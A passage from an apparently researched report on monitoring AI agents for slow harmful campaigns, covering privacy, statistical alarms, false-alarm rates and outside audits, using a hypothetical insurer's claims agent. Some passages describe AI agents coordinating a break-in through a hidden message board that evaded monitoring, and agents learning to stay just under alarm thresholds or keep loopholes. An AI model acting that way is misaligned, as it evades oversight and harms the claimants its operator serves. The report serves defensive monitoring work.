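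Clio is much worse at detecting small campaigns. If analysts sample one conversation in 100, a campaign of 500 conversations contributes about five to the sample, and Clio may discard a group that small. Tamkin and colleagues also point out that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent.

An insurer could cluster its agent's letters in the same way, and might find that the agent asks for contractors' estimates in an unexpectedly large share of them. To see that those letters go mainly to people with large claims, the insurer would also need to attach the claim's value to each letter.

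### The privacy cost of linkage

People discuss illnesses, debts and legal troubles with AI systems, so a service that links their conversations can assemble a detailed profile of someone who has done nothing wrong. Clio avoids this in ordinary research by discarding small groups of conversations and showing analysts only summaries.

Anthropic relaxes some of these protections when it looks for misuse. According to Tamkin and colleagues, safety investigations omit the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see these results. Anthropic needs to trace accounts because it can't ban a spam network without knowing which accounts belong to it.

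The two uses have almost opposite standards. In 2026 Anthropic, which now calls Clio "Anthropic Insights", let three outside research groups study summaries of Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out three tests of whether such data are anonymous. One is "no linkage", meaning that nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere, whereas the purpose of a campaign monitor is to make such matches.

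Each of the three studies also used its own random sample of conversations. This makes it harder to identify anyone by comparing studies, but it prevents researchers from following one user for months, which they would need to do to measure slow pressure.

Privacy protections can also hide mistakes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes research groups that each studied roughly 250,000 conversations but saw only categories and counts. It explains that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that the error is hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. If such a study seemed to show that an agent treated two groups differently, the researchers would have trouble checking whether the difference was real.

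Whether summaries protect people well enough is still disputed. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the summaries the three groups received, and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used their own copy of Clio and synthetic medical conversations. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases.

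Anthropic considers an attack like this possible on the real system, but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial College audit didn't adequately rule out their attack. They want formal guarantees, which mathematically limit what a published summary can reveal about any one person, though Tamkin and colleagues had found these difficult to apply to written summaries. The experiment by Annamalai and colleagues exposed no real user, but it showed that several informal protections can fail together.

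Formal privacy guarantees would suit published research better than enforcement. They make results depend very little on any one person's data, but an investigator needs results that identify particular accounts to stop a campaign.

### An operator's own agent

The insurer runs the agent, and its records tie every letter to the agent and to a claim number. It therefore knows the letters come from one source, so the problem of the three strangers doesn't arise.

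What the insurer has to decide is which records to join. This depends on the strategy it is looking for.

| Strategy | Records to join | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Every letter, call and offer to one person | Two departments may use different customer numbers |
| Discrimination | Second requests and claimants' ethnic groups | The insurer may not have recorded ethnicity |
| Obstruction | Second requests, claim values and dates of last contact | Staff may have recorded abandoned claims as "closed" |

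Privacy is less of an obstacle here because the insurer already holds most of these records. An analyst needs only the number of claims and second requests in each group to compare their rates, and no names. Ethnicity is more sensitive because the insurer might have to collect or estimate it just for this comparison.

Linking actions gets harder if the insurer divides the work among several agents. One might read claims, another write letters and a third approve payments, and each agent's log could look normal. Anderson cites work by Makins and co-authors showing that monitors that follow each agent separately can miss a task split among them. If every agent records the claim number, the insurer can reassemble the case, unless the agents also communicate through a channel it doesn't monitor.

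During a cybersecurity test in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI ran all the agents, but it had switched off its monitoring systems for the test. Anderson adds that OpenAI once cleared the message board without detecting it, and the agents later set it up again. Unlike the insurer's letters, a break-in is an open violation, but the case shows that an operator can miss what its agents do together even when it runs all of them.

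The company that supplies the insurer's AI model would find the pattern harder to detect. It might see the agent's letters, but it wouldn't normally learn which claimants gave up or which ethnic group they belong to. Its usage studies may also leave the insurer out. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published results, as did the 2026 studies by outside researchers, although Anthropic's safety investigations cover some business traffic. The insurer is therefore by far the best placed to see the pattern, but it may also profit from it.

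## How much data does a statistical alarm need, and how often is it wrong?

A statistical alarm needs hundreds of cases to detect a large gap between two groups, and thousands to detect a small one. If the harm is rare, most alarms will be false even when the monitor is good. So once the insurer has linked its agent's letters to claim values and ethnic groups, it must decide how large a gap warrants an investigation and how many needless investigations it will accept.

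Statisticians developed most of these methods for factories, medical trials and audits of prediction software. Most tests of them on AI agents involve agents that were hijacked or failed at a task, not slow harmful campaigns made of individually permitted actions.

### The four parts of a trigger

To build a distributional trigger, the insurer has to choose a statistic, something to compare it with, a window of time and a threshold. The table shows one possible trigger for each of the three strategies.

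| Strategy | Statistic | Comparison | Window | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Offers per claim after a refusal | Human adjusters | Three months | 50% more |
| Discrimination | Share of claims with a second request | Group B against group A | Three months | A gap of 5 points |
| Obstruction | Share of large claims abandoned | The year before the agent started work | Six months | Twice the earlier share |

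Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool in which an operator writes such triggers almost as they appear in a textbook. In its notation, the trigger for discrimination might read

```
trigger abs(second_request.prob(given: group_b, over: 90d)
          - second_request.prob(given: group_a, over: 90d)) > 0.05
```

A longer window makes a recent change look smaller. If a 6-point gap opens on December 1, then at the end of the month a three-month window will show a gap of about 2 points and a twelve-month window half a point. But a one-week window would contain only about 40 claims from group B, so the group's rate would jump around by chance.

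When there are few cases, FairMon can pull a rate towards an expected value. Suppose the insurer expects 20% of claims to get a second request and gives this expectation the weight of 20 claims. If two of a group's first three claims get a second request, the raw rate is 67%, but the smoothed rate is $(4 + 2)/(20 + 3)$, or 26%. This prevents some false alarms but delays real ones for small groups.

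### Three kinds of anomaly

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of unusual data. A point anomaly is a single value that is strange by itself, such as a claim open for 900 days. A contextual anomaly is a value that is strange only in its setting. For example, the insurer might expect second requests on 40% of claims after a hurricane but not in a quiet month. A collective anomaly is a set of values that are strange only together, like the 900 valid letters.

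Baumeister and colleagues ran FairMon on the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025. Software made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month, but its share for German content often fell below 80% and came close to 100% at weekends. An alarm that compared Sunday's decisions on German content with Wednesday's would go off every week, so an operator should compare Sundays with other Sundays.

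Slow drift is a collective anomaly in time, and a common way to catch it is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It adds up small excesses over the normal level:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k).$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's figure, $\mu$ is the normal level and $k$ is an allowance for harmless variation. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ passes a threshold $h$. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of low figures can't hide a later rise.

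Suppose the normal rate of second requests is 20%, the allowance is 1 point and the threshold is 8 points. The agent's rate then rises by half a point a week.

| Week | Rate | Excess over 21% | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 22.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 22.5% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 23.0% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 23.5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
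| 8 | 24.0% | 3.0 | 10.5 |

CUSUM raises the alarm in week 8. A simpler rule that triggers when a single week reaches 26% would raise it in week 12. The table leaves out chance variation, which is roughly 3 percentage points either way for an insurer with about 190 claims a week. With that much variation and no drift, each rule would produce about one false alarm a year, so CUSUM gives its warning four weeks earlier with a similar false alarm rate.

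### How many cases a comparison needs

Analysts usually plan a comparison so that it has 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the expected size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. For two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\bigr]}{(p_B - p_A)^2}.$$

Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 26% rate takes about 770 cases in each group, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. To get this number, multiply (1.96 + 0.84)² by the sum of the two rates' variances, 0.352, and divide by the squared gap between the rates, 0.0036. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

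| Rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 20% and 26% | 770 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |

The amount of data needed depends mostly on the square of the gap between the two rates. Shrinking the gap from 6 percentage points to 2 increases the data requirement more than eightfold. Rare decisions also require more data, because the same relative difference is a smaller gap in percentage points. If an agent accuses one group of fraud 50% more often than another, an analyst needs 7,700 cases per group when the rates are 1% and 1.5%, but only 290 when they are 20% and 30%.

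The insurer has four times as many claims from group A as from group B, which changes the calculation slightly. It needs about 510 claims from group B to detect the 6-point gap, which takes three months, and about 4,150 to detect a 2-point gap, which takes just over two years. A milder campaign can therefore do more damage before the alarm goes off. The agent will have sent group B about 80 excess letters by the time the insurer detects the 2-point gap, compared with about 30 for the 6-point gap.

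Some groups may be too small for a statistical alarm to work. If a third group files 100 claims a year, the insurer needs about 420 claims from that group to tell 26% from 20%, even with an unlimited supply of claims from group A. Collecting them would take more than four years, during which the insurer may replace its AI model several times. Changing the alarm's threshold would not make up for the missing data, but the insurer could pool its figures with other insurers' or have people read matched pairs of files.

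Obstruction looks easier to detect. In the earlier example, the share of large claims that were abandoned rose from 1% to 3%, and 770 claims from each year would be enough to show the increase. The insurer handles 2,000 large claims a year, so it would have 770 in about five months, plus the time it waits before treating a silent claimant as having given up.

### Testing every day

These sample sizes assume that the insurer waits until it has enough claims and then tests once. In practice, it will want to test more often. If it tested each day's claims separately at the 5% level, an agent that treated everyone alike would set off about 18 false alarms a year, with a 51% chance of at least one in the first two weeks. If it retested all the claims so far every day, the chance of a false alarm would grow more slowly because the tests share most of their data, but it would still approach 100%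 as testing continued.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in a common way of monitoring AI products, where one language model scores another's answers. Li reran a test at the 5% significance level after every new observation, on data in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on one dataset and 67% on another. When Li introduced a change in the first dataset, 16 of the 60 runs raised an alarm before the change happened.

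One fix is to make each test stricter than the last. The insurer could use a level of 2.5% for the first test and halve it for each later test, so that the levels never add up to more than 5%. This is valid, but the tenth test would have a level of 0.005% and would miss almost everything.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a better one. They imagine a gambler who suspects that a system is unfair and bets on each decision before seeing it. The gambler starts with $1. For each pair of claims, one from each group, let $b_t$ be 1 if the group B claimant gets a second request and 0 otherwise, and define $a_t$ in the same way for group A. The gambler's wealth $K_t$ changes by the rule

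$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,(b_t - a_t)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the share of the wealth that the gambler stakes. A negative $\lambda_t$ is a bet that group A gets more requests. The table follows five pairs with a constant stake of 0.2.

| Pair | Who gets a second request | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the group B claimant | 1.2 | $1.20 |
| 2 | Neither | 1 | $1.20 |
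| 3 | Only the group A claimant | 0.8 | $0.96 |
| 4 | Only the group B claimant | 1.2 | $1.15 |
| 5 | Only the group B claimant | 1.2 | $1.38 |

If both groups have the same rate, wins and losses are equally likely, and the gambler's wealth stays at $1 on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it will *ever* reach $20 is at most one in 20. So the insurer can check the wealth after every pair, forever, raise the alarm at $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid.

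With rates of 20% and 26%, the gambler wins in 20.8% of pairs and loses in 14.8%. At a stake of 0.2, reaching $20 takes a little over 600 pairs on average, which is in the same range as the 770 cases for a single test, but individual runs vary a lot. The real method takes longer because it has to learn a good stake from earlier pairs. In experiments with credit, census and health insurance data, Chugg and colleagues found that betting usually detected unfair models sooner than repeated conventional tests with the same false positive rate. It also worked when a model became unfair partway through.

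The insurer may want to allow a small gap. Chugg and colleagues do this by subtracting the tolerance from each difference before the bet, but the test can then need much more data. The amount needed grows roughly with $1/(\Delta - \varepsilon)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the true gap is 6 points and the tolerance is 5, detecting the violation takes about 36 times as much data as detecting that any gap exists.

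In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, allowing a 5-point gap between men and women. A gap of about 17 points took around 200 queries to establish. A gap of 9 points took about 2,350 on average, and a quarter of those audits reached the 4,000-query limit without an answer. When they could test only the 3,362 people who actually earned more than $50,000, most audits of models with gaps of about 8 points ended without an answer.

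### When the guarantee fails

An anytime-valid test's limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the test's assumptions hold. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tried one on software that corrects forecasts of things like electricity use and traffic. Their test assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, it raised a false alarm in at most one run in 60. On real data that nobody had tampered with, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although the guarantee would have allowed only about seven. The alarms also triggered an automatic correction, which in one case made the forecast error 12 times worse.

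Insurance claims aren't exchangeable either, since a storm produces hundreds of similar ones in a week. The betting test for group gaps is less fragile, because it allows both groups' rates to rise and fall over time as long as they stay equal to each other. But a storm that mainly hits group B's neighbourhoods could still trigger an alarm. The gap would be real, but the alarm wouldn't show what caused it, so letting the alarm automatically change the agent's behaviour would be a mistake.

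*E-valuator* (2025) applies the same family of tests to AI agents. It turns a model's scores for each step of an agent's work into an alarm with a controlled false positive rate. The alarm is for judging whether a single task is going well and does not test for patterns across thousands of finished cases.

Older methods can also control false alarms, but they can miss more real changes as a result. Li also tested Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold set on 60 runs of unchanged data. It raised false alarms in 8% and 3% of runs on the two datasets. But when the scoring model became slightly more lenient after a real version change, Page–Hinkley detected the change in just 8% and 40% of runs. The betting test detected it in 97% and 83%, with false alarms in 3%.

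### What a monitor can promise

Instead of waiting for an alarm, the insurer might want a running estimate of each group's rate. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, study monitors that produce such estimates, treating each decision as the toss of a coin whose bias may change. After each toss, the monitor gives an interval $M_t$ that should contain the true value $\rho_t$. They distinguish two promises, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error:

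$$\text{pointwise: for every } t,\ \ P(\rho_t \in M_t) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

$$\text{uniform: } P(\rho_t \in M_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, a pointwise sound monitor has a 95% chance of being right on any date chosen in advance, but over a long enough period it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. A uniformly sound monitor has a 95% chance of never being wrong. An insurer that checks only on December 31 can use a pointwise sound monitor, but one that checks every day and acts on the first bad figure needs a uniformly sound one.

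The stronger promise requires wider intervals. Cano and colleagues give formulas for a coin that never changes, and with $\delta$ at 5% they produce these margins:

| Claims observed | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±6.1 points | ±13.1 points |
| 2,000 | ±3.0 points | ±6.7 points |
| 8,000 | ±1.5 points | ±3.4 points |

After a year, the insurer's pointwise intervals are 18.5% to 21.5% for group A and 23% to 29% for group B, so the gap is visible because they don't overlap. The uniform intervals are wider, at 16.6% to 23.4% for group A and 19.3% to 32.7% for group B, and they overlap. The betting test would usually have found the gap within months, because it tests only for a difference and doesn't estimate each rate.

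None of this shows how the agent will behave next year. Cano and colleagues prove by example that no monitor can guarantee long-run fairness without assumptions about change. In their example, a coin lands tails on every toss up to some unknown point and heads on every toss after it. However many tails the monitor has seen, the long-run share of heads could be 0% if the switch never comes or 100% if it does. The insurer's agent could likewise treat both groups equally for 10,000 claims, then stop after a software update.

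A monitor can infer more if it assumes something about how the system changes, but the assumption has to be right. Suppose a system alternates between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, but rarely switches. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. A monitor that assumes a single unchanging coin could observe only the first coin for months and report a bias toward heads with high confidence. An agent that behaves differently in storm season could mislead the insurer in the same way. To avoid this error, the monitor needs to know how long the system takes to go through its phases.

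Another workable assumption is that each event changes the population by a known amount. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a bank whose lending affects its customers' credit scores. If a default lowers one person's score by a point, it lowers the average of a group of $N$ people by $1/N$. A monitor can add up these changes to track the gap between two groups' average scores without knowing how the bank makes its lending decisions. The insurer has no such formula for how its letters affect claimants.

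### Rare campaigns and false alarms

Suppose one case in 10,000 is a harmful campaign, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Among a million cases:

| | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful campaigns | 100 | 90 |
| Honest cases | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or 0.9%. In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

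$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Better recall would hardly help, since the share of real alarms would rise only to 1% even if the monitor caught every campaign. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

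*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem with AI agents. When attacks made up 2% of runs, a detector with an AUC of 0.88 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only one alert in 250 would be real. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alerts were real when all the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% were real when all the harmless runs were hard to tell from attacks.

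*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a detector of failed tasks. In the test data, where 87% of runs failed, nearly every flag was correct. If only 1% of runs failed, 6% of flags would be correct. The paper argues for setting the threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle. An insurer that receives 10,000 honest claims a year and has the staff to investigate 50 of them can accept a false positive rate of 0.5%.

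An alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per call or per episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor that reads an agent's internal activity for signs that it is about to leak information. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per call, the monitor flagged 59% of episodes at least once. Stopping the agent at every flag would therefore interrupt most episodes.

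A second check can remove most false alarms. If an independent reviewer with the same 90% recall and 1% false positive rate checked all 10,089 alarms, about 181 would remain, and 81 of them would be real. But this works only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the first check. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from several mainstream agent monitors were false. The monitors often gave false and true alarms similar suspicion scores, so checking the same scores again would not have separated them.

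False alarms are a much smaller problem for a trigger that tests an agent's whole record. The base rate is then the share of agents that follow a harmful strategy, not the share of cases. Suppose 10 of 100 insurers have agents that treat two groups unequally, and each insurer runs one test with 80% power at the 5% level. The tests would flag eight of the 10 unequal agents and four or five of the 90 fair ones, so nearly two thirds of the alarms would be real. Nobody knows the true share of harmful agents, but it could easily be higher than one in 10,000, because a carelessly chosen target can affect every case an agent handles.

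### Many groups and many measures

That advantage shrinks if each insurer runs many tests. Suppose an insurer compares each of five smaller ethnic groups with the largest group on second requests, waiting times, offers and abandoned claims, for a total of 20 tests. At the 5% level, an average of one test will raise a false alarm even if the agent treats everyone alike. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

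The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test has a significance level of 0.25%. At that level, telling 20% from 26% takes about 1,460 cases per group instead of 770.

The insurer could avoid the correction by combining everything into one overall figure, but that can hide harm concentrated in one place. Li simulated a drop in quality that affected only one topic on one measure. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected a mild drop, however much of the data it checked. A monitor that tested each topic separately could detect it, even after correcting for the number of tests. The insurer should probably choose a few comparisons in advance, such as second requests on large claims, and treat any others as leads to check on new data.

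False alarms can also fall unevenly on different groups. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that limiting the overall false positive rate doesn't limit the rate within each group. If the monitor wrongly flags 40 of 8,000 honest claims from group A and 60 of 2,000 from group B, the overall rate is 1%, but the rate is 0.5% for group A and 3% for group B. If every flag delayed payment, the monitor would itself be treating the groups unequally.

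### Agents that learn the threshold

If someone holds the gap at 4.9 points to stay under a 5-point threshold, group B still receives 98 extra letters a year. An agent can end up there without knowing about the threshold. If training rewards low payouts and penalises alarms, behaviour that stays just under the limit will receive the most reward. Similarly, the model in SocioHack kept old loopholes while adapting to the wording of each patch.

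This can leave a visible trace, which economists call bunching. They look for it in tax data, where people sometimes report suspiciously many incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Suppose a regulator sets a 5-point limit and collects yearly figures from 300 insurers, and 50 of the gaps lie between 4 and 6 points. If insurers weren't responding to the limit, these 50 should divide fairly evenly around it, perhaps with a few more below because large gaps are rarer. If 43 are just below the limit and seven just above, chance is a very poor explanation. If each gap were equally likely to fall on either side, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in a million times.

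A single insurer can run the same test on its agent's actions. If it bans more than three consecutive raises of under 5%, it should look for a cluster of raises at exactly 5%. Some clustering would occur anyway because people like round numbers, so the insurer should compare the figures with those from before the ban. It could also set the limit at an unusual number such as 4.7%, where a cluster would have no innocent explanation.

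Bunching shows that something is responding to the threshold, but it doesn't show that the motive is bad. An insurer that conscientiously corrects its agent whenever the gap approaches 5 points would produce the same pattern. An agent that settles at 3 points would cause no bunching at the limit.

A betting test with no tolerance is harder to evade by keeping the gap below a threshold, because a lasting gap of 4.9 points, or even 3, increases the gambler's winnings until the alarm goes off. But with enough claims, it will also flag gaps too small to matter. The insurer could instead keep the threshold secret, or watch an outcome that the agent isn't penalised for, such as the share of claimants who give up.

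### A baseline that already contains the harm

Many triggers compare an agent with its own past, which works badly if the past was harmful. Suppose the insurer's agent makes second requests on 60% of large claims from its first day, and the insurer uses the first year as the baseline. The monitor will then treat 60% as normal, and it will raise an alarm if somebody later fixes the agent and the rate falls to 20%.

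A baseline that keeps updating has a different weakness, which is that it adapts to gradual change. Suppose an alarm goes off when a month's rate differs by 3 points from the average of the previous three months. An agent that adds one point a month is always exactly 2 points above that average, so its rate could go from 20% to 44% in two years without an alarm. Han and Qu saw something like this in their weather data, where the worst error registered as only mildly unusual because the monitor's sliding window had already filled up with bad readings.

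Comparing two groups over the same period avoids the problem for discrimination, since equal treatment is a natural baseline that doesn't depend on history. Pressure and obstruction are harder to detect because they may affect everybody, so the insurer needs an outside reference, such as its human adjusters' figures from before it deployed the agent. However, those adjusters may have had the same payout target.

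In Li's method, people score a fixed set of 200 answers before monitoring begins, and the scoring model then rescores items from this set at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these old answers, so if the scores move, the scoring model must have changed. The insurer could create a similar reference by having independent adjusters decide which documents 200 old claims needed, then giving the agent the same files every month.

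Li's test measures how much the model's disagreement with people has changed since the start, so the initial disagreement counts as normal. If an insurer used the same method on an agent that had always asked for too much, it would learn only that the agent's behavior hadn't changed. The insurer should instead compare the agent's requests directly with the adjusters' decisions.

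## What can outside auditors detect without the operator's logs?

Outside auditors can find pressure and discrimination if enough customers share their letters, but they can rarely measure obstruction without the operator's records. The alarms in the previous section relied on figures that the insurer holds, such as how many claims each ethnic group filed. Journalists and researchers don't have these figures, so they have to collect or create the evidence.

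### Ways to audit from outside

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) took a method that researchers had long used to catch discrimination by people and adapted it to internet platforms. Lecture slides from Penn HCI list the paper's five designs: reading the code, asking users, scraping, "sock puppets" (automated accounts that pose as users) and crowdsourcing. Reading the code requires the operator's help and would reveal little about an AI agent, because nobody writes out a language model's behaviour as rules. The table compares the other four designs and the older method of paired testers.

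| Design | What the auditor does | How much of a campaign the auditor sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired testers | Sends two people who differ in one trait to make the same request | Often only the first steps | A person's time for every case |
| Sock puppets | Runs automated accounts | All of it, if the service needs only messages | Many accounts, kept active for as long as the campaign lasts |
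| Scraping | Collects pages that anyone can open | Almost none of a private case | Little, until the website changes |
| User survey | Asks customers what happened | All of it, as far as they remember | Hundreds of respondents |
| Donated data | Collects customers' own messages | All of it, including cases they abandoned | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their privacy |

Scraping works well when each case is a single public page. In a 2013 study described in the Penn HCI slides, Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. The insurer's letters are private, so auditors could not scrape them.

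Sock puppets work well for auditing chatbots because the auditor doesn't need real damage, such as a damaged roof, to start a conversation. The audit of companion apps described earlier used them, but its conversations were brief. Suppose an auditor suspects that an app resists 30% of goodbyes from new users and 45% from users who have stayed for six months. Confirming this would take about 160 accounts of each kind, and the auditor would have to keep 160 of them chatting for six months. The operator might notice their regular behavior and ban them.

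The State Farm plaintiffs' poll of 799 policyholders was a user survey. It covered whole claims, but it relied on respondents' memories, and respondents could not see what other claimants' letters said. Donated letters would be better evidence. But people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer, so an auditor should recruit policyholders when the storm hits, before anyone knows how their claims will go.

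Some outside access has also disappeared. Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). According to *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023), external methods built for one platform generally don't transfer to others, so auditors often have to start again.

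### A paired test of the insurer's agent

On paper, paired testers could detect the insurer's unequal second requests like this:

1. Recruit pairs of policyholders with similar houses, one from each ethnic group.
2. Have both file the same storm claim, with the same photographs and the same missing receipt.
3. Have both answer every letter on the same day, in the same words.
4. Count the pairs in which only one tester receives a second request.

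At the original rates of 30% and 45%, the auditor would need about 160 pairs. A typical result would be 50 pairs in which only the group B tester got a second request and 26 in which only the group A tester did. An agent that treated both groups alike would produce a split that uneven in fewer than 1 in 100 audits. If the two testers in a pair usually got the same answer, fewer pairs would be enough.

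The auditor would need 320 insured houses with real storm damage, because claiming for invented damage is insurance fraud. Even if a regulator allowed invented claims, the insurer could send someone to inspect the roof, who would find no damage. The testers would also have to pay contractors for estimates, and a claim on their record might raise their premiums. They could legally ask the agent which documents a storm claim requires, but they would then see only the first step.

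Testers who could stay to the end would be good at detecting pressure, because they could refuse every offer and record how many more arrived. They still couldn't measure abandonment, because their script determines when they give up. Measuring how many people a second request drives away requires data from real claimants.

It would be more practical to pair real claimants, as Riian Wynn did informally when she compared her claim with her neighbour's. After a storm, an auditor could ask several hundred households to forward every letter and then match similar claims. A regulator could also order the insurer to run 320 invented files through a copy of its agent. This might take an afternoon, but the insurer would know which files were the test.

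### Turning complaints into evidence

One complaint about a valid second request proves very little, but pooled complaints can reveal a pattern. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that many reporting systems don't deliberately pool their reports, and that these systems appear to have had little impact beyond the individual reports.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that needs only the reports and one outside figure, each group's share of everyone who deals with the system. Call that share $\mu_G^0$ for group $G$, and let $\mu_G$ be the group's share of the reports. The test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that

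$$\mu_G > \beta \mu_G^0,$$

where $\beta$ is a chosen threshold. A $\beta$ of 1.5 means that the group is over-represented by half. One version of the test uses the kind of betting described in the previous section, so the people running it can check after every report.

Over-representation in reports doesn't prove greater harm, because some groups may complain more readily. Suppose group $G$ is over-represented by a factor of $\beta$ and files at most $b$ times as many reports per harmful incident as the whole population does. Dai and colleagues prove that the group's rate of harm is then at least $\beta/b$ times the average. For example, if $\beta$ is 1.75 and $b$ is 1.25, the group's members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

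The next table applies this to the insurer, assuming that 10% of people who get a second request complain. The last row shows what happens if group B's members complain half as often.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Second requests | 2,400 | 900 | 27% |
| Complaints, equal reporting | 240 | 90 | 27% |
| Complaints, group B reports half as often | 240 | 45 | 16% |

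With equal reporting, group B is over-represented by a factor of 1.36. A betting test with a well-chosen stake would need about 200 complaints, or about seven months, to show that group B is over-represented at all. Showing that the factor is above 1.2 would take more than 1,000 complaints, or over three years. In the last row, group B looks *under*-represented, so the test would almost certainly raise no alarm even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

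This kind of silence is likely in the insurer's case. People can't tell from one reasonable letter that others are getting fewer letters, and someone who has given up on a claim may not want to fill in another form. An auditor could estimate the reporting rates by surveying a random sample of claimants, including people who never complained. The auditor also needs a reliable figure for each group's share of claims. If group B actually filed 27% of them, it would not be over-represented.

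Dai and colleagues tested their method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set $\beta$ at 2. The betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. The researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for, which made the task easier than discovering an unknown pattern. Some of the reports came from doctors and manufacturers, who are legally required to report, but nobody has that duty on behalf of insurance claimants.

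Their second test used 2019 applications to three large mortgage lenders. The researchers counted it as harm when a lender refused an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they compared 115 groups by race, sex and age. The refusals were real, but the researchers simulated who would complain. The table gives the average number of reports the betting test needed before its first alarm.

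| Threshold $\beta$ | If applicants with healthy finances report most | If applicants with poor finances report most |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 4,629 |

In every version of the experiment, the groups that the betting test flagged had, on average, at least 1.65 times the overall rate of harm. A faster test was less reliable. When applicants with poor finances reported most and $\beta$ was 1.6, it flagged groups whose rate was only 1.05 times the overall rate.

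An auditor can also use the method to look for obstruction by grouping claims by size. If large claims make up a fifth of all claims but produce half the complaints, the auditor has a reason to investigate. The method can't detect pressure that falls equally on everyone, because no group is over-represented. A rival company could also distort the results by submitting hundreds of fake reports. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that research on audits run jointly by several parties had not yet dealt with untrustworthy participants.

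### What investigators had in 15 American cases

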